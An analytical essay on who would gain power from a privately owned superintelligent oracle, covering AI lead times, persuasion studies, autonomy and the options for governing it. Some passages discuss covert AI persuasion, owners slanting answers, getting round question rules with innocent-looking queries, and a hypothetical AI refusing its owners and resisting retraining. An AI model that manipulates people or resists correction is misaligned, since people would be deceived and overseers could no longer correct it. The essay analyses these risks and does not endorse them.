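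Evidence from current AI systems suggests that leads are short. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, compared benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

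The cost of using a given level of ability also falls very quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that cost $1 million when the oracle was new would cost about $77,000 a year later and $6,000 the year after that. Small countries and medium-sized companies could then afford uses that had required a superpower's budget.

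Thieves could end the monopoly sooner. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues maintain that espionage would make any AI advantage short-lived. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who copies them and has enough computers to run them has the oracle. An oracle would be better protected from spies than an AI that a company sells access to, because the precautions that stop it from getting out also make it harder for spies to get in. The owners would still reveal something whenever they acted on an answer. If they sold a new battery based on one, for example, a rival could buy it and take it apart.

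These figures may understate the lead. Raschka's comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, and Forethought notes that companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. If the leading company held back its best model for three months, the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison would be about six months behind that model. Outsiders might not know how large the lead was, since company leaders could conceal how capable their internal systems were.

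Companies also restrict what outsiders can ask. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. There are good safety reasons for this, but it also means that a model can be on sale everywhere while only a small group, which always includes the owner, can get the answers most useful for gaining power.

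The largest uncertainty is whether a short lead in time would remain a small lead in ability. Cotra writes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but that the same gap could become vast if AI greatly accelerated AI research. If some measure of ability doubles every six months, a company three months ahead leads by about 40%. If it doubled every two weeks, the same three months would make the company's system about 90 times as capable.

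An oracle could contribute to that acceleration by answering questions about how to build a better oracle. Its owners would still have to run the experiments, which takes chips and time, so progress would probably be slower than with agents that did the research themselves. The owners could also ask how to hold their rivals back. The oracle would give good advice on all the ways Forethought lists for a leader to extend a temporary lead, which include buying up more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.

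The owners could make their monopoly permanent by force. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could stop every other AI programme by threat or by war. This assumes the actor already has the advantage, so it doesn't explain how the owners of an oracle would get one. But it does mean that their lead would only have to last until they could prevent anyone else from catching up.

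### Whether talk of superintelligence already gives its builders power

Some critics think that power comes from talking about superintelligence rather than from owning one. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls such talk an "apparatus of power" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine from December 2025. On this view, company leaders who warn of catastrophe present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps them justify enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. Meanwhile, governments give less attention to people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs.

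O'Sullivan also argues that the prophecy helps to fulfil itself. Investors fund general AI because they hear that it is near, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI research are left short of funding. Merton's bank run works the same way, but here the people building the technology make the forecast.

The essay's best evidence is the struggle over OpenAI in November 2023. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode matters to the question of who would really decide what an oracle is asked, because the people with formal authority lost within days.

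A claim can serve the interests of the person making it and still be true. Oil companies, for example, benefit from the true belief that oil is useful. O'Sullivan is right that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. But it has been much harder to treat very capable AI as only a story since OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. O'Sullivan also concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk, which later informed more grounded policy.

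The criticism also fits some writers on superintelligence much better than others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the heads of AI companies are among the people most likely to stage a coup, and they want governments to oversee those companies more closely, so company leaders can't use their argument to justify lighter regulation. O'Sullivan's point is strongest as a warning about timing, since a company can attract money and political favours by saying it is close to building a superintelligence, whether or not it ever builds one.

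## What a privately held oracle would mean for human autonomy

Most people would never compete with an oracle's owners for markets or territory, but the oracle could still affect how much control they have over their own lives. *Autonomy* is the capacity of a person or a people to govern their own life by their own reasons. People can do well without it. A man whose family secretly arranges his career may get an excellent job, but he did not choose it. Autonomy doesn't require people to work everything out alone, since a patient who picks a doctor and follows the doctor's advice has good reasons for doing both.

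A private oracle could threaten autonomy in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. Suppose a nurse is deciding whether to leave a hospital whose directors own the only oracle. The directors could *predict* that she will stay even without a pay rise. They could *steer* her by answering her questions about her career with true statements that make staying look best. She could also *depend* on them, if nurses can no longer work without the oracle and the directors decide who may use it.

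### Telling people what they will choose

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, argued in a 1960 paper and several shorter pieces that a decision like the nurse's can be her own even if somebody can predict it. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he imagines an observer who knows the exact state of someone's brain and wants to tell that person whether they will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. Reading the prediction changes the brain state it was based on. If the observer revises the prediction to allow for this, reading the new version changes the brain state again, and the corrections never end, a problem Morgenstern also saw in economic forecasts. A sneeze is different, because hearing that it is coming does not stop it. MacKay uses this difference to distinguish voluntary from involuntary actions, and thinks the distinction holds even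 if physics fixes everything the brain does.

The argument goes slightly too far, because a prediction can still be correct after people have heard it, as some election forecasts are. Someone who loves porridge and doesn't care what scientists think may read the prediction "porridge" and still eat porridge. But MacKay is right that this person could have eaten the prunes instead. A prediction given to the person choosing becomes, in his words, "an invitation to choose how to act".

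Now suppose the diner always does the opposite of what anyone announces, eating prunes if the announcement is "porridge" and porridge if it is "prunes". Neither announcement can be correct. Announcing a percentage does not help either. If the diner eats porridge whenever the announced chance of porridge is 50% or less, and prunes whenever it is higher, every figure will be wrong.

Defying a prediction doesn't require free will. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst describes a simple device that is told whether it will turn on a red or a green light, and then turns on the other one. Even a predictor with unlimited computing power cannot give this device a correct prediction. The nurse's ability to falsify an announcement therefore doesn't prove that she has free will, but it does let her influence whether the announcement comes true.

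### Predictions that their subjects never hear

MacKay accepted that if the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept quiet could in principle predict a choice perfectly. The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that even silence might not be enough. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considers someone who can work out the secret prediction without hearing it. Applied to the contrary diner, his argument runs as follows:

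1. The predictor infers the diner's choice from some body of information.
2. The diner has the same information, and enough time and computing power to draw the same inference.
3. The diner would rather surprise the predictor than eat the better breakfast.
4. If the information implied that the diner will choose porridge, the diner would work this out and choose prunes.
5. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

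According to Scriven, surprising the predictor must be worth more to the diner than the difference in value between the best and worst options. If porridge is worth 5 to the diner and prunes 3, a successful surprise must be worth more than 2.

Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor and the diner each have to work out what the other will calculate, so the more computing power one has, the more the other may need. Scriven's argument shows that for any predictor there could be a diner who defeats it, but not that one diner could defeat every predictor. If only the predictor finishes in time, the prediction is correct and the diner never learns what it was.

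This reply is convincing, and it applies to the nurse because she cannot out-calculate a superintelligence. She could still make herself harder to predict by tossing a coin. Scriven notes that if someone picks truly at random among *n* options, a predictor will be right only one time in *n*. But if the nurse lets a coin decide whether she changes jobs, she is no longer choosing for her own reasons.

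Who has the prediction matters more for her autonomy. If the oracle tells her that she will stay without a pay rise, she can stay, leave, or ask for an extra £3,000 anyway. If it tells only the directors, the prediction remains true and she goes without the £3,000. Her reasons for staying are still her own, so the prediction has not by itself made her choice less free, but she has lost the chance to respond to it. The directors also have a motive to keep it from her, because telling her might make it false.

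Scriven argued that someone with secret information that predicts an opponent well should save it until the gain is very large, because acting on it reveals it. An oracle's owners might therefore leave few signs of their most valuable predictions. Scriven also applied his result to God, and concluded that God could foresee the choices of contrary people only by hiding the forecast from them or removing their ability to defy it. An oracle's private owners would have the same two options for predicting such people.

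### Véliz on prediction as power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues more broadly against predicting people in her book *Prophecy* (2026). Its main lesson, as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), is that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge".

Véliz illustrates this in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* with a story about Louis XI of France. The king's astrologer predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week, and she did. Louis decided to have the man thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, so Louis let him live. The astrologer had made up this prediction, using the king's belief in prophecy to save his own life.

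Much of Véliz's case concerns predictors who guess, lie or don't know the limits of their knowledge, and she includes today's chatbots among them. These criticisms would not apply to an accurate and honest oracle. Véliz also argues that there are no facts about the future. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Even if Véliz is right, reliable odds would be enough to give an oracle's owners an advantage over other people.

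She goes further and treats accuracy about people as a sign of control. Jailers, she points out, have no trouble forecasting a prisoner's whereabouts the next day. But control is only one source of accuracy. A shopkeeper may know that a regular customer will buy a newspaper, and pollsters can often foresee a landslide in a free election. Her criticism fits an oracle best when its announcement helps cause the outcome it predicts, as in a bank run.

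Other parts of Véliz's argument become stronger as predictors improve. In her book's postscript, as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, she writes that people who did not try to predict others' lives would have less interest in watching them. A better predictor makes each piece of personal data more useful, so an oracle's owners would have more reason to collect it. Véliz also worries that forecasts hide who is responsible for a decision. If a bank refuses loans because of forecasts that are often wrong, customers can point to its mistakes, but if the forecasts are right 99 times in 100, a customer who is wrongly refused will find it much harder to be taken seriously.

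Véliz recommends treating predictions as invitations to defy them, which is close to MacKay's view. She gives the example of Joe Frazier, who beat Muhammad Ali in 1971 after Ali had publicly predicted an easy win. This is good advice for anyone who hears the prediction, but it would not help the nurse, because the directors have not told her their prediction.

### How far a conversation can move people

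A good argument gives people better reasons for what they do, so persuading them does not always amount to steering them. Experiments can measure how much people's views change, but they can't easily separate steering from this kind of persuasion.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical condition, the conversations shifted people's ratings by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective methods would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up with one model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained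 after a month.

The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. The most persuasive conditions were also less accurate, with about 30% of claims false compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An oracle that made only true statements would therefore probably be almost as persuasive, because its owners could still choose which of many true statements people saw.

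*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and had chosen the issues themselves.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
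|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a contest among 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

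Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such influence would matter most just before a vote or a purchase, or if people talked to the system regularly.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no sign that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour, so opinion surveys may be a poor guide to how people act.

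An AI's influence seems to depend on whether it is trying to persuade. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, an AI instructed to raise money for Save the Children got people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional fundraisers got them to give 7 pence more. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, some after discussing it with ChatGPT and some after discussing it with a human adviser. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed how much they gave.

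The best evidence that steering is harder in ordinary life comes from a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

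Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts in support of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Secret persuasion had less effect partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the secretly targeted users never saw basic income mentioned. Assuming those users were unaffected, the effect on the rest was still only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

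Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, which is fair for chatbots that have to wait for a chance to persuade. An oracle's users would give it that chance by asking about the decisions they face. In a smaller test from the same project, which is closer to that case, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers to users' own questions may therefore have roughly half the effect of open persuasion, while looking like ordinary answers.

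### A kind owner can still dominate

Suppose the hospital's directors never steer anyone, and for ten years they have answered all the nurse's questions promptly and fairly. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), explains why she might still be unfree. He starts from the case of a slave with a kind master. The slave may go years without hearing an order, but only because the master chooses not to give one. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. He defines freedom as the absence of domination.

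The directors have this kind of power if they can withhold the oracle's answers, ration them, or slant them by selecting and wording true statements to suit themselves. This power can affect the nurse even if they never use it on her. For example, she might decide not to report an accident at the hospital because she doesn't want to risk losing access to the oracle, and the directors may never learn that she considered reporting it.

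In the oracle's first year, it is reasonable to say that withholding an answer interferes with nobody, because people managed without the oracle before and losing it leaves them where they began. This is less reasonable once nurses have stopped learning how to work without it, because losing access then leaves them worse off than if it had never existed. Pettit allows that a chemist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine is interfering with the customer.

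Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the directors will almost certainly go on answering, then on their view the nurse has lost almost no freedom. The objection has some force if interference is unlikely because the directors are decent people, though decent owners can die, sell the hospital, or change their minds. If it is unlikely because the nurse keeps quiet about accidents, she is giving up freedom to keep her access.

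### Delphi and the value of controlling the answers

Many ancient Greeks relied on an oracle that other people controlled. From about the eighth century BC, cities and kings sought advice from the temple of Apollo at Delphi on wars, laws and new colonies. Delphi rationed access by giving favoured cities the right to ask their questions first.

The oracle at Delphi also gave a corrupt answer at least once, if Herodotus is right. He says the Spartan king Cleomenes had an influential man there persuade the priestess to declare a rival king illegitimate. Sparta deposed the rival. When the plot came out, the man fled and the priestess lost her position. In 356 BC the neighbouring Phocians seized the sanctuary, and they later used its treasure to pay soldiers. The war that followed lasted ten years and ended with Philip of Macedon holding the Phocians' votes on the council that oversaw the temple.

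A true answer could also mislead. Rosamond, in *The Future-Oracular*, recalls King Croesus of Lydia, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He attacked, and the prophecy came true because he destroyed his own empire.

According to Rosamond, Delphi also gained power from the questions it received. Visitors came from all over the Greek world, and the priests learned about current events from their questions. They could use this knowledge in later answers, which strengthened their political position. A modern oracle's owners could do the same. If 30 of a country's 100 largest companies asked in one week how to move money abroad, the owners would know that a currency crisis might be coming without asking the oracle anything.

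Delphi's influence depended on people believing in it, and sceptics could always doubt that a god was speaking. An accurate oracle would give people much better grounds for belief. That would make its answers more useful, but it would also give anyone who controlled those answers more power over the people who needed them.

### How readily people defer

People already hand some decisions to much weaker systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens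 of thousands of such cases daily.

Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and tell them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. A few later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. A company that trained its oracle to please its customers might therefore encourage dependence without intending to.

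The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to a system is not always harmful. A driver who uses satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but still decides where to go.

An honest oracle would mainly remove the false beliefs. Suppose someone asks whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The oracle can accurately report which species live there and how many jobs the project would create. If the person then asks which matters more and adopts the oracle's answer, they may not have made the judgement themselves, even though they have the facts right. Owners could reduce this risk by having the oracle predict the consequences and leave the weighing to the user. Users might not welcome that, and if the oracle did weigh the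 consequences for them, they might not examine its answer closely. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion looked less critically at its reasoning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the concern from individuals to whole societies. Governments and companies have had to give some weight to what people want because they needed people to do the work. As AI systems take over more of that work, people lose influence over those institutions. This could happen through ordinary competition, without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

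A pure oracle would cause only part of this, because people would still have to carry out its answers, but it could take over much of their judgement. If a ministry's officials sent every hard question to the oracle and signed whatever came back, the ministry would probably outperform one that relied on its own staff, so others would copy it. The officials would keep their jobs, but their own views, and voters' efforts to change those views, would matter much less.

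*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption matters less here, because the oracle is already superintelligent. Officials might not give in so completely, however, since ministers who wanted to keep their authority would have a reason to overrule the oracle now and then.

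### What people would gain from good advice

Refusing good advice would be a poor way to protect autonomy, because people can better act on their own reasons when they know more about what they can do. A patient who learns from the oracle of a treatment that no local doctor had heard of gains an option. A tenant who can ask it whether an eviction is lawful no longer has to take the landlord's word for it.

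People also rely on experts whose work they cannot check, and few airline passengers feel less free because they could not design the plane. But passengers can choose another airline and investors can choose another stockbroker, whereas a single private oracle leaves people with no second opinion of the same quality. The comparison with experts therefore supports using an oracle, but not leaving one owner in sole charge of it.

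The benefit could be greatest for people who now have the least access to knowledge. Wealthy people can already pay for excellent lawyers and doctors, so an oracle open to everyone would improve other people's advice more than theirs. The 2026 comparison with human experts suggests that even persuasive AI, if it became cheap, could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents, and that citizens might end up better informed if what the AI told them was accurate. These are good arguments for sharing an oracle's answers, but they hardly apply to an oracle whose owners keep the answers to themselves.

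### What open access would change

Opening the oracle to everyone would help most against being predicted, though it would not end prediction. The nurse could ask what the oracle would tell the directors about her. The oracle would do the calculation for her, so she would not need the computing power that Lewis and Richardson showed she lacked. If she was determined to defy the answer, no definite answer would be correct, and an honest oracle would have to tell her that.

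Even with equal access to the oracle, the directors might still know more than she does, because they have her personnel file and perhaps her work emails, while she has no such information about them. Open access would reduce their advantage over her, but if everyone can ask about everyone else, many more people could predict her, including her landlord and her former husband.

Even if everyone had access to the oracle, its owners could still steer people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence even if all users had equal access, for example by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. An oracle's owners could likewise slant everyone's answers at once. With more users, more people might notice a pattern and compare answers. But they would have nothing equally capable to check the answers against, and a slant that appeared in every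 answer would be hard to tell from the truth.

Dependence could become worse if the owners open the oracle voluntarily, because they can close it again, and by then billions of people may have arranged their work around it. Everyone would be in the nurse's position, including the officials who might otherwise have restrained the owners. Giving people copies to run themselves would remove the owners' power to cut them off, though people might still be unable to manage without an oracle. It would also remove any way to stop someone from asking how to make a weapon.

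## Who should decide what an oracle is asked

Giving everyone a copy of the oracle would free a nurse from the control of her hospital's directors, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make a plague. Leaving the only copy with the directors would keep it from other people who might misuse it, but the more completely owners control an oracle, the less protection everyone else has from them.

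OpenAI accepts both parts of this dilemma in *Introducing AI Futures*. It rejects a world in which any malicious individual can "trivially cause great harm" to millions of people, but also thinks no company or small group of companies should control the economy or the basic structure of society.

The danger depends on how many people can question the oracle. Suppose one person in a million would use it to kill as many people as possible. If 100 people have access, there is about a 0.01% chance that the group includes such a person. If a billion people have access, about 1,000 of them would use it that way. But wanting to rule people is much more common than wanting to kill them, so a group of 100 with sole access might well include several who would like to govern everyone else, and nobody outside the group would have equally good advice.

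### Rules about the questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed some rules in *Thinking inside the box*. The owners could publish a list of their questions in advance, or ask only questions approved by a nine-tenths vote. They could also ask the oracle not to answer if the answer would be very disruptive.

A published list of what the oracle may be asked would embarrass owners who wanted to ask how to rig an election, but it would not stop them from asking in secret. To enforce the list, someone other than the owners would have to keep a complete record of the oracle's inputs. Owners could also work towards a forbidden answer through permitted questions. For example, a general who may not ask how to stage a coup could claim to be studying readiness and ask how each of 300 officers would react to a sudden order to move troops.

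Publishing the list of questions can also do damage. The question "Will this bank survive the month?" might frighten depositors as soon as it appeared, whatever the oracle later answered.

The vote is a much stronger restraint, provided that the voters are not just the owners. A few people could no longer question the oracle on their own. But a nine-tenths rule protects only minorities larger than a tenth. If 8% of the voters live in a region with valuable minerals, the other 92% could approve a question about the cheapest way to take the minerals from them. The rule also allows 11 voters in 100 to block a question about a vaccine, or to demand a favour for letting it through. And people have to vote before they know how dangerous the answer is. The answer to an innocent question about why a virus spreads slowly might include instructions for making it spread faster.

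It is also unclear who should vote. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but said the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for doing so.

Of these rules, only the clause about disruption depends on what the answer contains. Its weakness is that the word "disruptive" is too broad. A cheap cure for cancer would disrupt hospitals and drug companies, and proof that the owners had bribed a minister would disrupt the government. An oracle that followed the clause literally might withhold both.

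A refusal also gives information away. Suppose a terrorist thinks there is a 10% chance that a cheap way to make a certain poison exists. The oracle refuses to answer 95% of the time if the method exists and 5% if it does not. After a refusal, the terrorist should put the chance at about 68%. The oracle could hide more by also refusing many harmless questions, but honest users would then lose those answers.

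The clause also fits badly with the safest designs. It requires an oracle to decide whether to answer based on the effects of its answer, but counterfactual oracles and Bengio's Scientist AI gain nothing from those effects. Bengio's guardrail, which leaves the decision to ordinary code, is a better way to apply the clause, but the owners control that code.

A small group of keyholders might be more practical than a mass vote. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) mentions a lock that would let a set number of parties jointly disable important AI hardware remotely. The same mechanism could restrict what the oracle is asked, so that it accepts a question only if, say, five of seven keyholders approve.

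Suppose each of seven keyholders has a 20% chance of approving an abusive question and a 20% chance of rejecting a useful one. If they decide independently and five must approve, they allow an abusive question only about 0.5% of the time, but they also block about 15% of useful questions. Requiring all seven to approve would make abuse almost impossible but block 79% of useful questions. The low chance of abuse depends heavily on the keyholders deciding independently. If one president appointed all seven and they always voted together, the chance of abuse would be 20%.

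### Private companies and their shareholders

Rules need someone with the power to enforce them, so much depends on who owns the oracle. Defenders of private ownership usually point to competition. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published in November 2026, says competition gives people choice and helps "prevent a concentration of power".

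This is a fair defence of an industry with several similar companies, but the owner of the only oracle has no competitors. A private company might still be good at preventing misuse by its customers, since it can close their accounts and would face lawsuits if its oracle helped a customer poison a city. But it has no similar reason to refuse requests from its own chief executive.

Bostrom's paper defends a different kind of private ownership, in which people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He calls this *open global investment*. Governments would still regulate the companies but would promise not to seize them. Rival powers might then prefer to buy a stake rather than race or resort to sabotage. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and does not claim great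 confidence in it.

He concedes that poor people would own very little, but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at about 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else.

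That comparison is good evidence about who would receive the profits, but weaker evidence about who would choose the questions. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If these classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of all shares, the holders of the last 1% would have about 85% of the votes. Bostrom offers the vote numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread as well. Even then, shareholders elect a board and seldom see what managers do day to day.

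A more basic problem is that shareholders share interests that conflict with everyone else's. If the managers ask the oracle for the highest price patients would pay for a new drug, every shareholder gains, however many there are. Spreading the shares widely would protect shareholders from one another, but would protect patients only if they owned a reasonable share themselves.

The promises against seizure also have a drawback. Bostrom suggests spreading the company's data centres over several countries, which would make it harder for a corrupt president to capture the oracle, but also for an honest one to take it from owners who were abusing it.

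### National and international projects

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence matters too much to national security to leave to start-ups, and that the US government would end up running the project to build it. A government could probably protect an oracle from misuse by outsiders, such as thieves and terrorists, better than a company could.

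A national project does badly at protecting outsiders from the owners. Bostrom points out that a US project would give no ownership or influence to the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Americans might not have much say either. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Harry Truman, the vice-president, did not know until after President Roosevelt's death. If an oracle were kept just as secret, most of Congress could not object to what the president asked it.

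A milder version of this problem has already come up. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump in September, objects to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access to the most advanced AI models. The signatories wanted the government to publish the framework it uses to review these models, but did not ask it to stop reviewing them.

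An international project would include more people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favours one as the most desirable of the feasible proposals. It concedes that such a project would be more centralised than regulated private companies, which could lead to abuse of power, and that bureaucracy might worsen its decisions.

Bostrom doubts that control would pass to an international body at all. The governments and investors who now hold power would have to agree to give some of it up, and negotiating a treaty could take longer than building the technology. This is a serious objection to waiting for such a body, but not to preferring one if it could be set up in time.

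A clear advantage of having a board of rival governments decide what an oracle is asked is that each member would try to block questions aimed at itself. India would not let Pakistan ask where Indian missiles were. But governments also share some interests. All of them might be happy to ask how to identify the organisers of a protest before it starts, and nobody on a board made up only of governments would object.

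### Releasing it to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, defended open release in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He argued that if anyone can download a model, power will not end up with a few companies, and large institutions will be able to hold malicious users in check because they have more computing power.

Open release gives the best protection against owners, because nobody can cut people off or see what they ask, but it is the weakest arrangement against misuse. The argument about large institutions works best where defence is about as easy as attack. In cybersecurity, a government with a thousand times as many chips as a criminal can find and repair flaws faster than the criminal can exploit them. But someone trying to create a plague needs only one good answer, and the government's extra chips might not produce a vaccine in time. Release is also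 permanent, since nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded. Zuckerberg himself wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as it approached superintelligence.

TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reports that Altman has contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. Selling access is a compromise, but it is less open than it sounds, because billions of customers could use a company's oracle without any of them deciding what it refuses to answer or what its owners ask it in private.

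Sharing also depends on the first owner's decision. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress is fast enough, the first project to build AGI will at some point determine what happens next. The project might give power back by publishing its models, but that would be its own choice. A promise to share an oracle later is therefore much weaker than an arrangement that others can enforce before anyone builds it.

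### An oracle that refuses its owners

Developers could try to make the oracle itself refuse abusive questions, whoever asks them. Two companies have published documents describing how they want their models to behave in such cases.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair and open means, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account.

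OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists five values, including human agency and, as the foundation, faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. That promise restrains the company's customers but gives little protection if its own leaders seek power. Anthropic's instruction is stronger on this point because it tells the model to refuse Anthropic as well.

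Both documents keep the developer in charge of correcting its models. OpenAI subjects its models to human oversight. Anthropic allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector, but not to lie to the company, sabotage its work, or resist being paused or retrained. So if Anthropic's leaders wanted help with a power grab and Claude refused, they could train a version that would help, and Claude would not be allowed to resist the retraining.

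An oracle's refusal to answer its owners protects the public only to the extent that it reduces the owners' control. Any refusal reduces that control, because the owners can no longer get every answer they ask for. But if they can still correct the system, they can retrain it to answer, and the public is safe only until the retraining is done. To make the refusal last, developers would have to build a system that its owners could not correct. The public would then have lasting protection from the owners, but nobody could repair the system if it had learned the wrong idea of legitimacy.

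An oracle is quite likely to misjudge whether a request is legitimate, because honest and dishonest people often ask the same questions. An officer planning a coup wants to know which colleagues would join, and so does the investigator trying to prevent it. Refusing both leaves the country less able to defend itself, but to answer only the investigator, the oracle has to work out who is asking. It has only the information its owners give it, and they could give it forged court orders.

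Temporary refusals are still useful because retraining a large model takes time and skilled staff. A leader who wanted to remove the refusal would have to involve more people, any of whom might object. That advantage would shrink if AI systems did the retraining. Owners could also keep a second model that never had the refusal. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its main, generally available models, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

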